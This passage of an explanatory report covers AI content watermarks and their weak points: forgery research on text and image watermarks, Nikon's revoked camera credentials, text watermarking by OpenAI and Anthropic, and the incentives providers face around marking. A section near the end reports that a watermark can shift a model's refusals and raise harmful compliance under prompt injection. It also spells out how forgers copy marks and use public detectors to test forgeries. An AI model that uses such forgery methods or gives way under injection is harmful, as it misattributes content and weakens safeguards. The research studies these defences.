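Checking that many would take a newsroom a long time, given the daily limit and the ban on bulk checks. More likely, the detector was unusually prone to error on these pictures, or they had passed through an AI tool at some stage. The update suggests that Google accepted that something on its side needed to change, but it does not by itself show which explanation was right. Google would have reason to make the detector stricter if it had found false watermarks, and to make the label clearer if it had found edited photographs.

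The politicians had more to lose than Google, because the label made them look like people who post fakes. Google's main interest is in keeping the detector credible. Good safeguards would not have helped the politicians or Google, because a filter that blocks harmful requests is not meant to stop someone from tidying up an ordinary photograph, and it does not affect a detector's mistakes.

The wording "made or edited" also covers very different pictures. If someone did use Google's AI to put tears on Levy Armstrong's face, the White House picture should get the same label as a portrait whose background the AI had tidied. A detector that showed which part of an image had changed would distinguish the two, provided that the watermark covered only the edited area.

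### How often a positive result is right

A detector will sometimes be wrong even when no chatbot or retouched photograph is involved. False alarms make up a larger share of its positive results when few of the files it checks are marked, and Google's service is large enough that it could produce many.

Suppose people check a million files a day, roughly the number of requests Google reports, and the detector finds 95% of marked files and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. The table compares a day when 10% of the files are marked with a day when 1% are.

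| | 10% of files marked | 1% of files marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked files | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Marked files that the detector finds | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| Unmarked files | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Unmarked files that it wrongly flags | 900 | 990 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 99.1% | 90.6% |

The last row shows the share of flagged files that are marked, for example 95,000 ÷ 95,900. When marked files become ten times rarer, correct detections fall to a tenth, but false alarms hardly change. In either case, the detector would wrongly attribute more than 300,000 files a year.

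Fact-checkers mostly upload pictures that already look suspicious, so a large share of them are likely to be marked, and a positive result will usually be right. Among politicians' official photographs, marked files may be as rare as one in a thousand, in which case about half of the positive results would be wrong. The same detector could therefore be reliable for Full Fact's daily work but unreliable for screening official photographs.

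The rates in this example are assumptions, because Google does not publish accuracy rates for the public detector. Rijo found none in the documents that accompany the site. The closest available evidence is Google's 2025 test of the partner version, which had a far higher detection rate than the next best method's 83.37% at the same 0.1% false-positive rate. Google ran that test itself, and not on the public website. The public detector's real false-positive rate could be much lower than 0.1%. If it were one in 100,000, the detector would wrongly flag about nine or ten files a day instead of 900 or more.

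Repeating a check is a good way to catch a chatbot's mistake, as The Intercept's experience showed. It is less useful with the detector itself, which would probably repeat its mistake on the same file. The camera original or an earlier copy of the picture would be better evidence for challenging a result.

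## Forged watermarks and forged credentials

The disputed labels on politicians' photographs seem to have been accidents, but someone could also forge an attribution on purpose. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that refuses harmful requests and an attacker who wants to blame it anyway. The attacker uses an unrestricted model to write something the provider's model would refuse, such as a text that promotes violence or denies a historical event. The attacker then adds the provider's hidden watermark, so that anyone who checks the text finds false evidence that the provider's model wrote it.

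Better filters don't prevent watermark forgery. The attacker needs genuine watermarked output to imitate, and can get it by asking the provider's tool for something harmless. Forgery makes the most sense against a provider with good filters, because if the filters were weak, the attacker could get the harmful content from the provider's own tool, with a genuine watermark already on it.

A forger can also make a real photograph or video look AI-generated by adding a provider's watermark, such as a fake Sora logo. People can easily doubt a logo, but they tend to trust a hidden watermark because they assume only the provider can add it.

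### Why one marked image can be enough

Some forgers need many samples of watermarked text. In the watermarks that Aremu and colleagues tested, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as favoured, and the model chooses favoured words more often than it otherwise would. The detector uses the key to count the favoured words in a text. A forger without the key can collect the provider's answers, learn which words appear unusually often, and train another model to prefer them. With 100 samples or fewer, at most 9% of the forged texts were both harmful and accepted as genuine. With 10,000 samples, the figure was 79% for a forger who had the same model as the provider and 63% for one with a weaker model.

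A forger can copy some image watermarks from a single picture. When a scheme hides its mark in the generator's starting noise, the detector runs the generator backwards to estimate that noise, then uses a secret key to recognise the mark. Estimating the noise doesn't require the key, so a forger with a public image model can do it too. The forger can't read the mark but can still copy it, because any picture that leads the detector back to the same noise has the same mark.

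Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of forgery that work this way. In a regenerated forgery, the forger makes a new picture from the copied noise. In an imprinted forgery, the forger slightly alters an existing picture, such as a real photograph, so that the detector finds the copied noise in it. They attacked two recent watermarks with no special defence, and gave the forger the same image model as the provider. The detectors accepted 92% to 97% of the regenerated forgeries and at least 98% of the imprinted ones. When the forger used an older model, the detectors still accepted 69% to 87% of the regenerated forgeries.

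The attack would not transfer directly to SynthID, whose image encoder adds its signal after the picture is finished. Wang and colleagues cite separate research in which watermarks of that type were forged.

### Testing for several keys

Aremu and colleagues propose a defence against forgers who learn to imitate a watermark from many samples. The provider keeps several secret keys and picks one at random to watermark each answer. The detector tests a submitted text for every key. If it finds none, it reports that the text is not the provider's. If it finds exactly one, it accepts the text as genuine, and if it finds two or more, it reports a probable forgery.

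A forgery tends to show more than one key because the forger's samples are a mixture. With four keys, about 2,500 of 10,000 answers would have each key's mark, and the forger can't tell from the text which key was used. A model trained on all the answers picks up some of each key's preferences, so its writing sets off the tests for several keys. A genuine answer should set off only one, because the provider's software used only one key to write it.

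Testing a text against four keys gives an unmarked text four chances to be flagged by accident, so the detector must use a stricter threshold for each key. To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, it allows each key a rate of about 0.25%.

Aremu and colleagues also prove a limit on the forger's chances. Suppose that a forged text sets off each key's test with the same probability *p*, and that the four tests are independent of one another. The probability that exactly one test responds is then 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)³. If the forger imitates the mark too weakly, no test responds, and if the forger imitates it too strongly, several do. The best choice is *p* = 1/4:

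4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.42

The forger therefore succeeds at most 42% of the time, however many samples he collects. That is a weak guarantee, and adding keys barely improves it. With *r* keys, the bound is (1 − 1/*r*)^(*r* − 1), which is 50% for two keys and 39% for eight, and never falls below about 37%.

The defense did better in experiments than the proof guarantees, because the forgers could not tune their imitation as precisely as the proof assumes. Across four text watermarks and two sets of harmful requests, using four keys cut one attack's success rate from 64–87% to 15–26%. Against a second attack, in which the forger retrained a model on the samples, the success rate fell from 82% to 6% on one set of requests and from 74% to 1% on the other. The paper's headline comparison, from as high as 87% to as low as 1%, combines the highest starting rate of the first attack with the lowest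 final rate of the second. The drawback for the provider was small, since the detector missed at most 3% of genuine outputs.

The defence depends on the forger being unable to sort the samples by key. When the researchers gave the forger samples labelled by key, forgeries succeeded up to 65% of the time. A forger without labels who grouped similar samples together did nearly as well against one watermark, at 62%, but in some tests failed almost completely against another. The protection a provider gets therefore depends a good deal on which watermark it already uses.

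Using several keys also doesn't stop a forger who copies a single picture, because the copy has the same key's mark as the genuine picture and the detector accepts it. Text has a similar weakness. Someone can insert the word "not" into a genuine answer, which reverses the meaning but leaves nearly all of the watermark in place.

The defence does have a useful side effect. With one key, a failed forgery looks like any unmarked text, and the provider never learns that somebody tried. With several keys, many failures show two or more marks, which is strong evidence of tampering. If each forged text had an even chance of doing this, a forger who published five of them would have a 97% chance of exposing the campaign:

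1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

An innocent user can produce the same result by joining paragraphs from separate answers. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector flag such a text for review rather than label it a forgery.

### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

Wang and colleagues designed Tripwire-WM, published in November 2026, to counter forgeries that need only one watermarked picture. Its watermark contains a summary of what the original picture shows, so a mark copied onto a different picture won't match it.

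The watermarks that Tripwire-WM builds on use only the signs of the starting noise values. The sizes of those values are random and unused, so they can hold the summary. The summary has to be in the noise before the picture exists, so the software generates every picture twice. It first makes a draft from the user's prompt. A neural network reduces the draft to 128 bits that describe its content, and the software writes those bits into the sizes by swapping some large values for small ones, and the reverse, in a way that keeps the noise statistically normal. It then generates the final picture from the adjusted noise. Because both pictures come from the same prompt, the draft's summary should fit the final picture.

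To check a picture, the detector estimates the noise, looks for the mark in the signs and reads the stored summary from the sizes. It also makes a new summary of the picture, compares the two summaries and returns one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the detector finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | The mark, and a summary that fits the picture | Accepts the picture as the provider's |
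| Unwatermarked | No mark | Rejects the picture |
| Unverified | The mark, but a summary too damaged to read, usually after heavy editing | Rejects the picture |
| Forged | The mark, and a summary of something else | Rejects the picture and alerts the provider |

A forger who knows the design could scramble the sizes so that the summary is unreadable and the verdict is Unverified. The detector has a second test for signs of scrambling, which let it flag between 67% and 98% of such forgeries as Forged, depending on the scrambling method. It rejected nearly all the others without an alert.

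The signs also contain the original picture's serial number, so the provider can use an alert to identify which of its outputs the forger copied. If the provider keeps the right records, it could then find the account that requested that output. But anyone can copy a picture its maker has posted online, so the account may belong to someone who did nothing wrong, like the customers whose keys were stolen in Microsoft's case.

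Wang and colleagues tested the system with captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and again gave the forger the provider's own image model. Tripwire-WM accepted none of the imprinted forgeries and at most 1.8% of the regenerated ones. SemBind, an earlier defence that also ties the mark to the content, accepted up to 55.0% of the imprinted forgeries and up to 46.2% of the regenerated ones. Tripwire-WM also accepted at least 99% of genuine pictures. It flagged every imprinted forgery and about 94% of the regenerated ones, while SemBind raises no alerts.

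The zero acceptance rate for imprinted forgeries comes from only 100 attempts against each version of the system, because imprinting is slow. The true rate could still be two or three in a hundred. Tripwire-WM did worse on a second collection of prompts, which people had written for image generators, accepting 10.0% to 13.4% of regenerated forgeries. Those prompts were less like the captions used to train the summarising network. Forgeries also passed more often when they resembled the picture the forger had copied the mark from. In the second collection, the detector accepted 4% of forgeries when the prompts for the forgery and the original picture had least in common, and about a quarter when they had most in common.

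This last weakness matters a great deal for fake pictures of public figures. The summary distinguishes a dog from a cat, but not one dog from another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a forgery showing the same scene with a different person would pass. A forger could therefore take the mark from a genuine picture of an anonymous old man in a hospital bed and put it on a fake picture of a senator in one. That would embarrass a provider far more than a forged picture of a dog.

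On MS-COCO, Tripwire-WM also flagged 0.4% to 1.0% of genuine pictures as forgeries. If it checked 100,000 genuine pictures and 100 regenerated forgeries, it would raise about 94 correct alerts and between 400 and 1,000 false ones, so at least four alerts in five would be wrong. An alert would therefore justify looking at a picture but would be poor grounds for suspending someone's account.

### What a public detector does to these defences

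Both defences assume that the forger cannot use the detector. Tripwire-WM also assumes that the summarising network stays secret, including which publicly available image-recognition models it uses. Nobody can realistically guess a watermark key, which is a random number, but a forger might be able to approximate a neural network. In the experiments, the detector accepted at most 9.2% of the adjusted forgeries when the forger guessed one of the three underlying models correctly, up to 60.2% when the forger attacked all three together, and up to 82.6% when the forger had the network itself.

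Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can keep its choice of model secret, because dozens of suitable models exist and it could also train its own. They tried an extra check that stopped all of these forgeries even after a leak, but they did not test it against a forger who knew about it, and researchers have defeated similar checks before.

A public detector weakens a watermark's secrecy because each answer gives a forger information about the mark. Young and colleagues call exploiting these answers an oracle attack, and recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens a detector to the public. When Gowal and colleagues described SynthID for images in October 2025, Google had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames, but only trusted testers could use the detector. Google opened it to the public a year later.

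The effect on randomized keys is easy to estimate. With a private detector, a forger who succeeds 26% of the time has to publish without knowing which forgeries will pass, and the failures may expose him. With a public one, he can test ten forgeries first. If each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

He can then publish only the one that passed. A daily limit like the one on Google's site would have to be very low to prevent ten checks.

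Against Tripwire-WM, a forger with a 1.8% success rate would need about 100 checks for an 84% chance of at least one success. Most of those checks would alert the provider, and if the detector required visitors to sign in, the alerts would all come from the same account. A careful forger would spread the checks over many accounts, but that takes more effort than uploading ten files. Tripwire-WM therefore seems better suited to a public detector than randomized keys are. However, Wang and colleagues did not test it with one, and they say a public version would have to limit checks.

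A provider would also have to decide which detection results to show the public. A verdict of "Forged" would help fact-checkers, since it could clear both a provider and a genuine photograph, but it would also help a forger learn which changes work. As a compromise for detection tools in general, Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and giving the rest to forensic investigators.

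### Marks that last and marks that resist forgery

An artist who watermarks pictures to protect copyright wants the mark to survive a thief's attempts to remove it. *MetaSeal* (2025), a paper on watermarks that contain digital signatures, points out that a mark used for attribution must also not link a picture to a source that did not make it.

These aims conflict because a mark lasts only if its detector still recognizes it after changes. Any change to the file invalidates Content Credentials, so they are hard to move to another picture but easily lost. A watermark survives a screenshot because its detector accepts many altered versions of the same picture, so a forger only has to produce something within that range. The inserted "not" is the simplest example. A text watermark that disappeared whenever somebody changed a word would prevent this, but it would also disappear whenever somebody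 corrected a typing error.

Cao and colleagues argue that a mark that survives editing but is easy to forge is unreliable, because attackers can copy it onto harmful pictures to give them a false origin. But if a mark resists forgery and disappears at the first edit, most of the provider's real output goes unidentified.

Defenses against forgery can make a detector reject genuine pictures that have been edited. In the experiments with Tripwire-WM, Wang and colleagues set the detector's tolerance so that it should accept 99.5% of unedited genuine pictures. When they raised that target to 100%, the detector accepted more genuine pictures, especially edited ones, but also up to 6% of imprinted forgeries. SemBind protects against forgery but makes the watermark less durable. On one set of blurred genuine pictures, the detector accepted 60.2% with SemBind and 84.1% without it. Another method,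 which looks for unusual distortions in the noise, wrongly called at least 95% of blurred genuine pictures forgeries.

Tripwire-WM loses much less, at most 3.1 percentage points in any of the editing tests, because it compares what pictures show, which edits such as blurring usually don't change. It is durable because its summaries of pictures are vague. A more detailed summary could distinguish one senator from another, but cropping or compression would probably change it more often, and the detector would then reject more genuine pictures.

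How people assign blame may affect whether a provider prefers durable marks or fragile ones that are harder to forge. If people blame a provider for any misuse of its output, it already benefits from fragile marks because they trace less misuse back to it. The risk of forgery gives it a second reason to prefer them, since fewer forgeries would pass as its own output. Fact-checkers would then fail to identify more fakes. If people blame a provider only when it is at fault, one with good safeguards has less to fear from correct attribution and can more readily accept a durable mark, as long as it can also disprove false attributions.

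Young and colleagues favour combining the two kinds of mark, as the C2PA standard allows, so that the watermark leads to a signed record stored online. A watermark copied onto another picture would then lead to the record of the original, and a website could make the swap obvious by showing a small copy of the original beside the suspicious picture. This relies on the provider keeping its records online and on websites showing them, and social media platforms' handling of Sora's credentials has not been encouraging.

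### Nikon's withdrawn camera certificates

Signed metadata can fail even when the signing key stays secret. In 2025, for example, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign false pictures.

On 27 August Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust. A newspaper could check that a signed picture had come from a verified Nikon camera, which would help show that the picture was not AI-generated.

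Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera can overlay two shots into one picture, and it accepted a file from a camera without a certificate as one of the two. Horshack combined a picture of the words "Hacked by Horshack!", taken with an uncertified camera, with a black frame from the certified one. The certified camera signed the result, and a public verification website accepted it. The encryption worked as designed and the certified camera had produced the file, but that camera had not photographed the scene, which is what a newspaper would have wanted the signature to prove.

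Horshack later got his camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes. Four months afterwards, Young and colleagues warned of a similar attack in which, as The Decoder summarises it, someone strips the marks from an AI-generated image and attaches a forged camera record. A list of trusted signers can catch a forged record, but it would not have caught the pug picture, because a Nikon camera had signed it.

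Nikon suspended the service shortly after confirming the flaw, but this only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing pictures as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service, because connecting would delete the certificate. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* quotes Horshack's explanation for the revocation, which is that repairing the camera's software would do nothing about pictures it had already signed, and these would continue to pass as genuine.

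Revocation did not solve the problem either, because the available checking tools could look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate but didn't do so by default. C2PA describes this check as optional. When Horshack made the tools check, they rejected his pictures, and he asked one tool's developers to have it do this automatically. The remaining weakness was in software that Nikon did not control, and Horshack thought the company had done everything it could.

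The repair also affected photographers who had used the service honestly. Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid and could not serve as proof of origin. C2PA's trusted time-stamps can help when someone steals a key on a known date, because signatures from before the theft may still deserve trust. Nikon's service had the flaw from its first day, so time-stamps could not identify a safe period. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the launch, that the service was still disabled.

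Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary cameras that work offline cannot provide high-confidence records, and recommend storing keys in a protected part of the hardware. They also point to a newer version of the standard, in which certificates indicate how secure the signing device is. Protected hardware alone would not have stopped Horshack, who never accessed the key. The camera also needed to control which pictures it would sign. AI providers that sign in their own data centres could make the same mistake if an editing tool signed any picture a user uploaded as though the tool had generated it, which would produce false records with valid signatures.

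Nikon could cancel every false signature at once, but the operator of a watermark has a harder choice. If forgers learned to copy Google's mark, Google could switch to a new key for new files. Its detector would still have to accept the old key to recognise the billions of files already marked, so it would also keep accepting the forgeries. If Google retired the old key, the detector would reject the forgeries but would also stop recognising every genuine older file.

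### Whether forgery has hurt a provider

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of someone forging a hidden watermark on harmful content and an AI provider taking the blame. Aremu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues rely on laboratory attacks and hypothetical examples. Horshack's forgeries were demonstrations that he publicised himself, and they embarrassed a camera maker. Google comes closest to being a real victim, because its chatbot may have wrongly linked Google's AI to the White House's altered photograph, but no forger was involved.

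One likely reason is that people who want to embarrass a provider have easier methods. NewsGuard's test of Sora showed that they can often get a misleading video with the provider's real marks by asking for it. A fake logo also takes less effort than a fake watermark. A hidden watermark is only worth forging if people check for it, and Google's detector website has been open to the general public only since October. The incentive to forge watermarks will grow if providers' filters improve and more people rely on detectors.

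The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful forgery looks the same as a genuine output. A detector with one key would confirm the false attribution. The provider could only deny it and ask outsiders to trust a search of its own records, as with a fake Sora logo.

A provider whose tool really had made a harmful picture could issue the same denial, and the easier a mark is to forge, the more believable that denial becomes. The design by Wang and colleagues allows an independent service to hold the keys and run the detector. That service could tell the public whether a disputed picture's watermark matched its content, so people would not have to rely on the provider's word alone.

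## OpenAI's text watermark and the incentive not to mark

OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text by about 2023 but did not release one until October 2026. Its published reasons for waiting included the risks that people would remove the mark and that it might stigmatise others, but not the risk of forgery. It also ran internal surveys to estimate how many users would leave if it added the mark.

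### The tool OpenAI held back

The Wall Street Journal broke the story in August 2024. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), OpenAI's staff had discussed the project for about two years, the tool had been ready for about a year, and releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". Columbia Journalism Review contrasted the delay with the pledge that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House in 2023 to help users recognise AI content.

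A survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a separate survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text "and a rival didn't". These results are compatible because the public includes teachers who want to catch copied essays, while ChatGPT's users include students who submit them.

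The software developer Simon Willison quoted the survey figures on his blog and argued that watermarking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only tool of its kind (Willison, 2024). With several good chatbots available, a determined cheat could choose one that didn't mark its text, so the watermark would fail to stop cheating and OpenAI would lose customers.

That argument depends on the words "and a rival didn't", which some coverage dropped. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* reported only that nearly 30% would use ChatGPT less if the watermark were in place. The answers to OpenAI's question are weak evidence of how many would leave if every chatbot marked its text. They also show only what people expected to do, and some who threaten to leave a service stay.

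### OpenAI's published reasons

After the Journal's report, OpenAI updated a post from that May, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). OpenAI described the watermark as highly accurate, even when someone paraphrased parts of the text. But it said bad actors could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting those characters.

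The third trick works because the words the key favours at each point depend on the words just before it. If the model writes a star after every word, the stars affect which words it chooses. Once someone deletes the stars, the detector calculates the favoured words from different preceding text and finds no pattern.

OpenAI also thought that the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Somebody who did the research and thinking themselves, and asked ChatGPT only to improve the prose, would hand in a marked text. Although the watermark rarely flagged human writing, even a low error rate would produce many false accusations across a very large volume of text.

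The risk to innocent writers is a serious reason for caution. Ease of removal is a weaker one, because OpenAI had accepted it for images. In the same post, the company said it had begun adding Content Credentials to all DALL·E 3 images and acknowledged that people could remove them. It explained that it had put images and sound first because they were widely thought to carry higher risks. That order is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left a finished text tool unused. The survey results provide a commercial reason, which OpenAI did not mention in the update.

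### What providers do with text in 2026

OpenAI changed course after the European Union's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. On 5 October it published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, in which it called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex within weeks, but only for users in the EU. Businesses that use its models through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

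The new watermark, textGrain, still has the weaknesses OpenAI described in 2024. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, which leaves less freedom in the choice of words. According to Rijo's headline, detection dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words changed.

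Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, marks text everywhere. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains that it was complying with EU law and did not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark. Anthropic has since extended the mark to many older models. For six of them, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the model's word choices are.

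The announcement lost Anthropic some goodwill. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office using Claude only to tidy or translate its own draft could stamp the document as AI work. Anthropic answered that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a proofread text would have little or no mark, though a translation would have one throughout. A harsher piece from the technology blog Daring Fireball, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), objected on principle that a writing tool must not give up any clarity to plant hidden clues about a text's origin, and no change to the detector would satisfy a customer who agrees.

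Both companies restrict who can check text. OpenAI takes applications from researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic offers a private preview to bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities, and to some business customers. The restrictions protect writers from amateur accusations and make it harder for forgers to test their work. They also mean that a harmful text can be traced to OpenAI or Anthropic only if an approved organisation happens to check it, whereas anyone can check an OpenAI picture.

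### How many image generators mark their pictures

Marking was far from universal before the EU's duty took effect. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and compared their practices with what the EU's AI Act would require. It found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%) and adequate labelling of deepfakes in four (8%).

Those are shares of tools, and the share of pictures with a mark may be quite different, because a generator with a billion users counts the same in this sample as one with a few million. Google had marked all its AI images for some time, so most pictures from the 50 tools could have had a watermark even though most of the tools didn't add one. For somebody looking for an unmarked tool, though, the share of tools is what matters, and there were 31 to choose from.

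The share has probably risen since. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking by August 2026, though signing a code is weaker evidence of marking than a marked picture.

### Watermarks and a model's guardrails

A provider might also hesitate to mark text because the watermark could make its model less safe. In *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, reported that the SynthID-Text watermark changed which requests models refused and which software tools they used when acting as agents.

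*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes a problem with text watermarks. Safety training carefully adjusts the probability of each word a model might pick next, and a watermark then shifts those probabilities as the model writes.

SynthID-Text is supposed to avoid this. It draws candidate words according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them in a knockout tournament with several rounds. In each round, the secret key and the preceding few tokens (generally four) determine a score for each word. The higher-scoring word advances, and ties are broken at random. Google's design keeps the model's probabilities unchanged *on average over all possible keys*.

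A worked example shows how much that phrase allows. Suppose that a model facing a dangerous request would begin its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and that scores are either 0 or 1. If the key gives "Sure" the higher score in the first round, "Sure" wins unless both candidates are "Sorry". If the key favours "Sorry", "Sure" wins only when both candidates are "Sure":

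Key favours "Sure": 1 − 0.9² = 19%

Key favours "Sorry": 0.1² = 1%

Equal scores: 10%

Equal scores are as likely as the other two outcomes together, so the average over keys is (19 + 1 + 10 + 10) ÷ 4 = 10%, the model's original probability. But a provider uses one key, and if that key happened to favour "Sure" in three rounds running, the chance of "Sure" would rise to 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the provider's software formats every conversation in the same way, the same tokens may come before the first word of every reply, so the key would push in the same direction each time. The opening word matters because a reply that starts with "Sure" is more likely to go on to comply.

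Lasso Security tested six models in SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting, which preserves the average, and found that the effect depended on the model and the key, as this reasoning would predict. The effect was also easy to miss in the total number of refusals. If, out of 100 requests, a watermark makes a model comply with 12 it used to refuse and refuse 12 it used to answer, the total stays the same even though 24 answers have changed. Lasso Security therefore compared answers to the same request with and without the watermark. On some models, the watermark changed more answers than adjusting the model's randomness setting did.

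The largest effects came under prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the model's input to override its rules. Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, a Spanish-language summary on a web-hosting company's blog, reported that the share of Gemma-3-27b's answers that changed rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. These second-hand figures need some care, because Blanco gave the number of models as seven and Lasso Security gave it as six. Lasso Security, which did the research, also has a product to sell.

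Evidence on general quality is more reassuring. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked text across about 20 million live Gemini responses, and *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing compliance with the EU's rules, notes that users' ratings showed no statistically significant decline. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. A judge comparing answers with and without the watermark called most pairs ties, and the watermarked answers won 50.1% of the time on one model and 51.5% on the other. On one measure, Llama scored 60.7% with the watermark and 63.8% without it, a small drop that was unlikely to be due to chance.

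These results don't contradict Lasso Security's. Gemini's users rated ordinary conversations, in which few people were attacking the model, and an overall rating can't reveal changes that cancel out. Ratings may also miss factual errors. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) found that watermarks could introduce errors even when the model had been given the correct facts. Limiting the watermark's influence at words that state a fact reduced the problem, though some accuracy was still lost under strong watermarks.

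Providers could probably protect refusals by leaving the first few words of a reply unmarked. They could also test several keys on harmful requests and choose one that doesn't weaken the guardrails. The effect on guardrails is therefore a good reason to test watermarks before release, but not to forgo them.

### An illustration with two providers

This example uses invented figures to show how the rules for assigning blame affect a provider's reasons to mark. Provider A and Provider B each make 10 million outputs a year. A has good filters and lets through one harmful output in 100,000, or 100 a year. It marks all its outputs and 80% of the marks survive, so people trace 80 harmful outputs to A. B lets through one in 1,000, or 10,000 a year, but marks nothing, so people trace none to B.

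Suppose also that each traced output people blame on a provider costs it $10,000 in lost business and legal work. Under fault-based blame, suppose the reasonable standard is at most one harmful output in 10,000, which A meets and B does not.

| Rule | Traced to A | Traced to B | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based blame, marking optional | 80 | 0 | $800,000 | $0 |
| Fault-based blame, marking optional | 80 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
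| Output-based blame, marking compulsory | 80 | 8,000 | $800,000 | $80 million |
| Output-based blame, marking optional, 50 forgeries of A's mark | 130 | 0 | $1.3 million | $0 |

Under output-based blame, A pays $800,000 for being the more careful company and can avoid the whole sum by dropping its marks. Doing so makes sense unless the marks are worth more than that to A, perhaps because some customers want proof of origin or because A learns from traced outputs how people got past its filters. Customers who dislike marks raise the bar further. If A earns $100 million a year, and 30% of its revenue comes from customers who would cut their use by a twentieth while B remains unmarked, A loses another $1.5 million:

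$100 million × 0.30 × 0.05 = $1.5 million

In that case, lost business is a bigger reason to drop the marks than blame. If the watermark itself weakened A's guardrails, so that 125 harmful outputs got through instead of 100, A could truthfully say that marking had caused harm.

Fault-based blame costs A nothing when people judge correctly, because its filters meet the standard. People will sometimes misjudge, though. If they wrongly call A careless over a quarter of the traced outputs, A pays $200,000, and the marks need to be worth only that much for A to keep them. B still pays nothing, because no file leads to it and so nobody asks about its filters. Marking would expose B to $80 million in blame, which gives it a strong reason to stay anonymous. Fault-based blame can reach B only through other evidence, such as a test that sends the same harmful requests to every provider, or reporters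 finding users who discuss the tool, as happened with Microsoft's Designer.

### Why compulsory marking makes safeguards pay

When both providers must mark their output, 80 cases of misuse are traced to A and 8,000 to B, which reflects the hundredfold difference in their filters. Customers who want unmarked output also no longer have a reason to switch from A to B.

The larger change is in what B gains from improving. Every harmful output that a marking provider stops saves it, on average, 80% of $10,000, or $8,000. A provider that doesn't mark saves nothing. Suppose B can buy a better filter for $5 million a year that cuts its harmful outputs from 10,000 to 1,000. Without marks, the filter is pure expense. With them, traced outputs fall from 8,000 to 800:

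7,200 × $10,000 = $72 million saved

Even A has more reason to improve its safeguards than when marking was optional, because it can no longer lower its count by removing the marks.

These gains depend on marks that last. If only 0.8% of B's marks survived, people would trace just 80 of its 10,000 harmful outputs, and B would look as careful as A. A company in B's position would therefore prefer a mark that satisfies the law and disappears soon afterwards. Such a mark is easy to get for text, since even OpenAI's detector finds so few marks after moderate editing.

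A provider's size can also mislead people under this rule. If A grew to a billion outputs a year with the same filters, people would trace 8,000 harmful outputs to it, as many as to B. To account for size, they would have to assign blame by the rate of harmful outputs rather than the count, and outsiders can't calculate that rate unless providers publish how many outputs they produce.

### What forgeries add

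Fifty forgeries raise A's total from 80 to 130 and its cost to $1.3 million. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) notes that one easy way to make a forgery is to edit a genuine marked text so that its meaning changes. Better filters would not reduce the 50 forgeries, so if A halved its own harmful outputs, its total would fall only from 130 to 90, or 31%. Forgery therefore makes spending on safeguards look less effective than it is.

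Under compulsory marking, the same 50 forgeries would add well under 1% to B's 8,000, so forgery harms the careful provider proportionally more. Fault-based blame protects A better here, because the standard of one harmful output in 10,000 corresponds to 800 traced outputs. Forgers would have to publish 720 files with A's mark before A's record looked substandard.

### If one scandal does most of the damage

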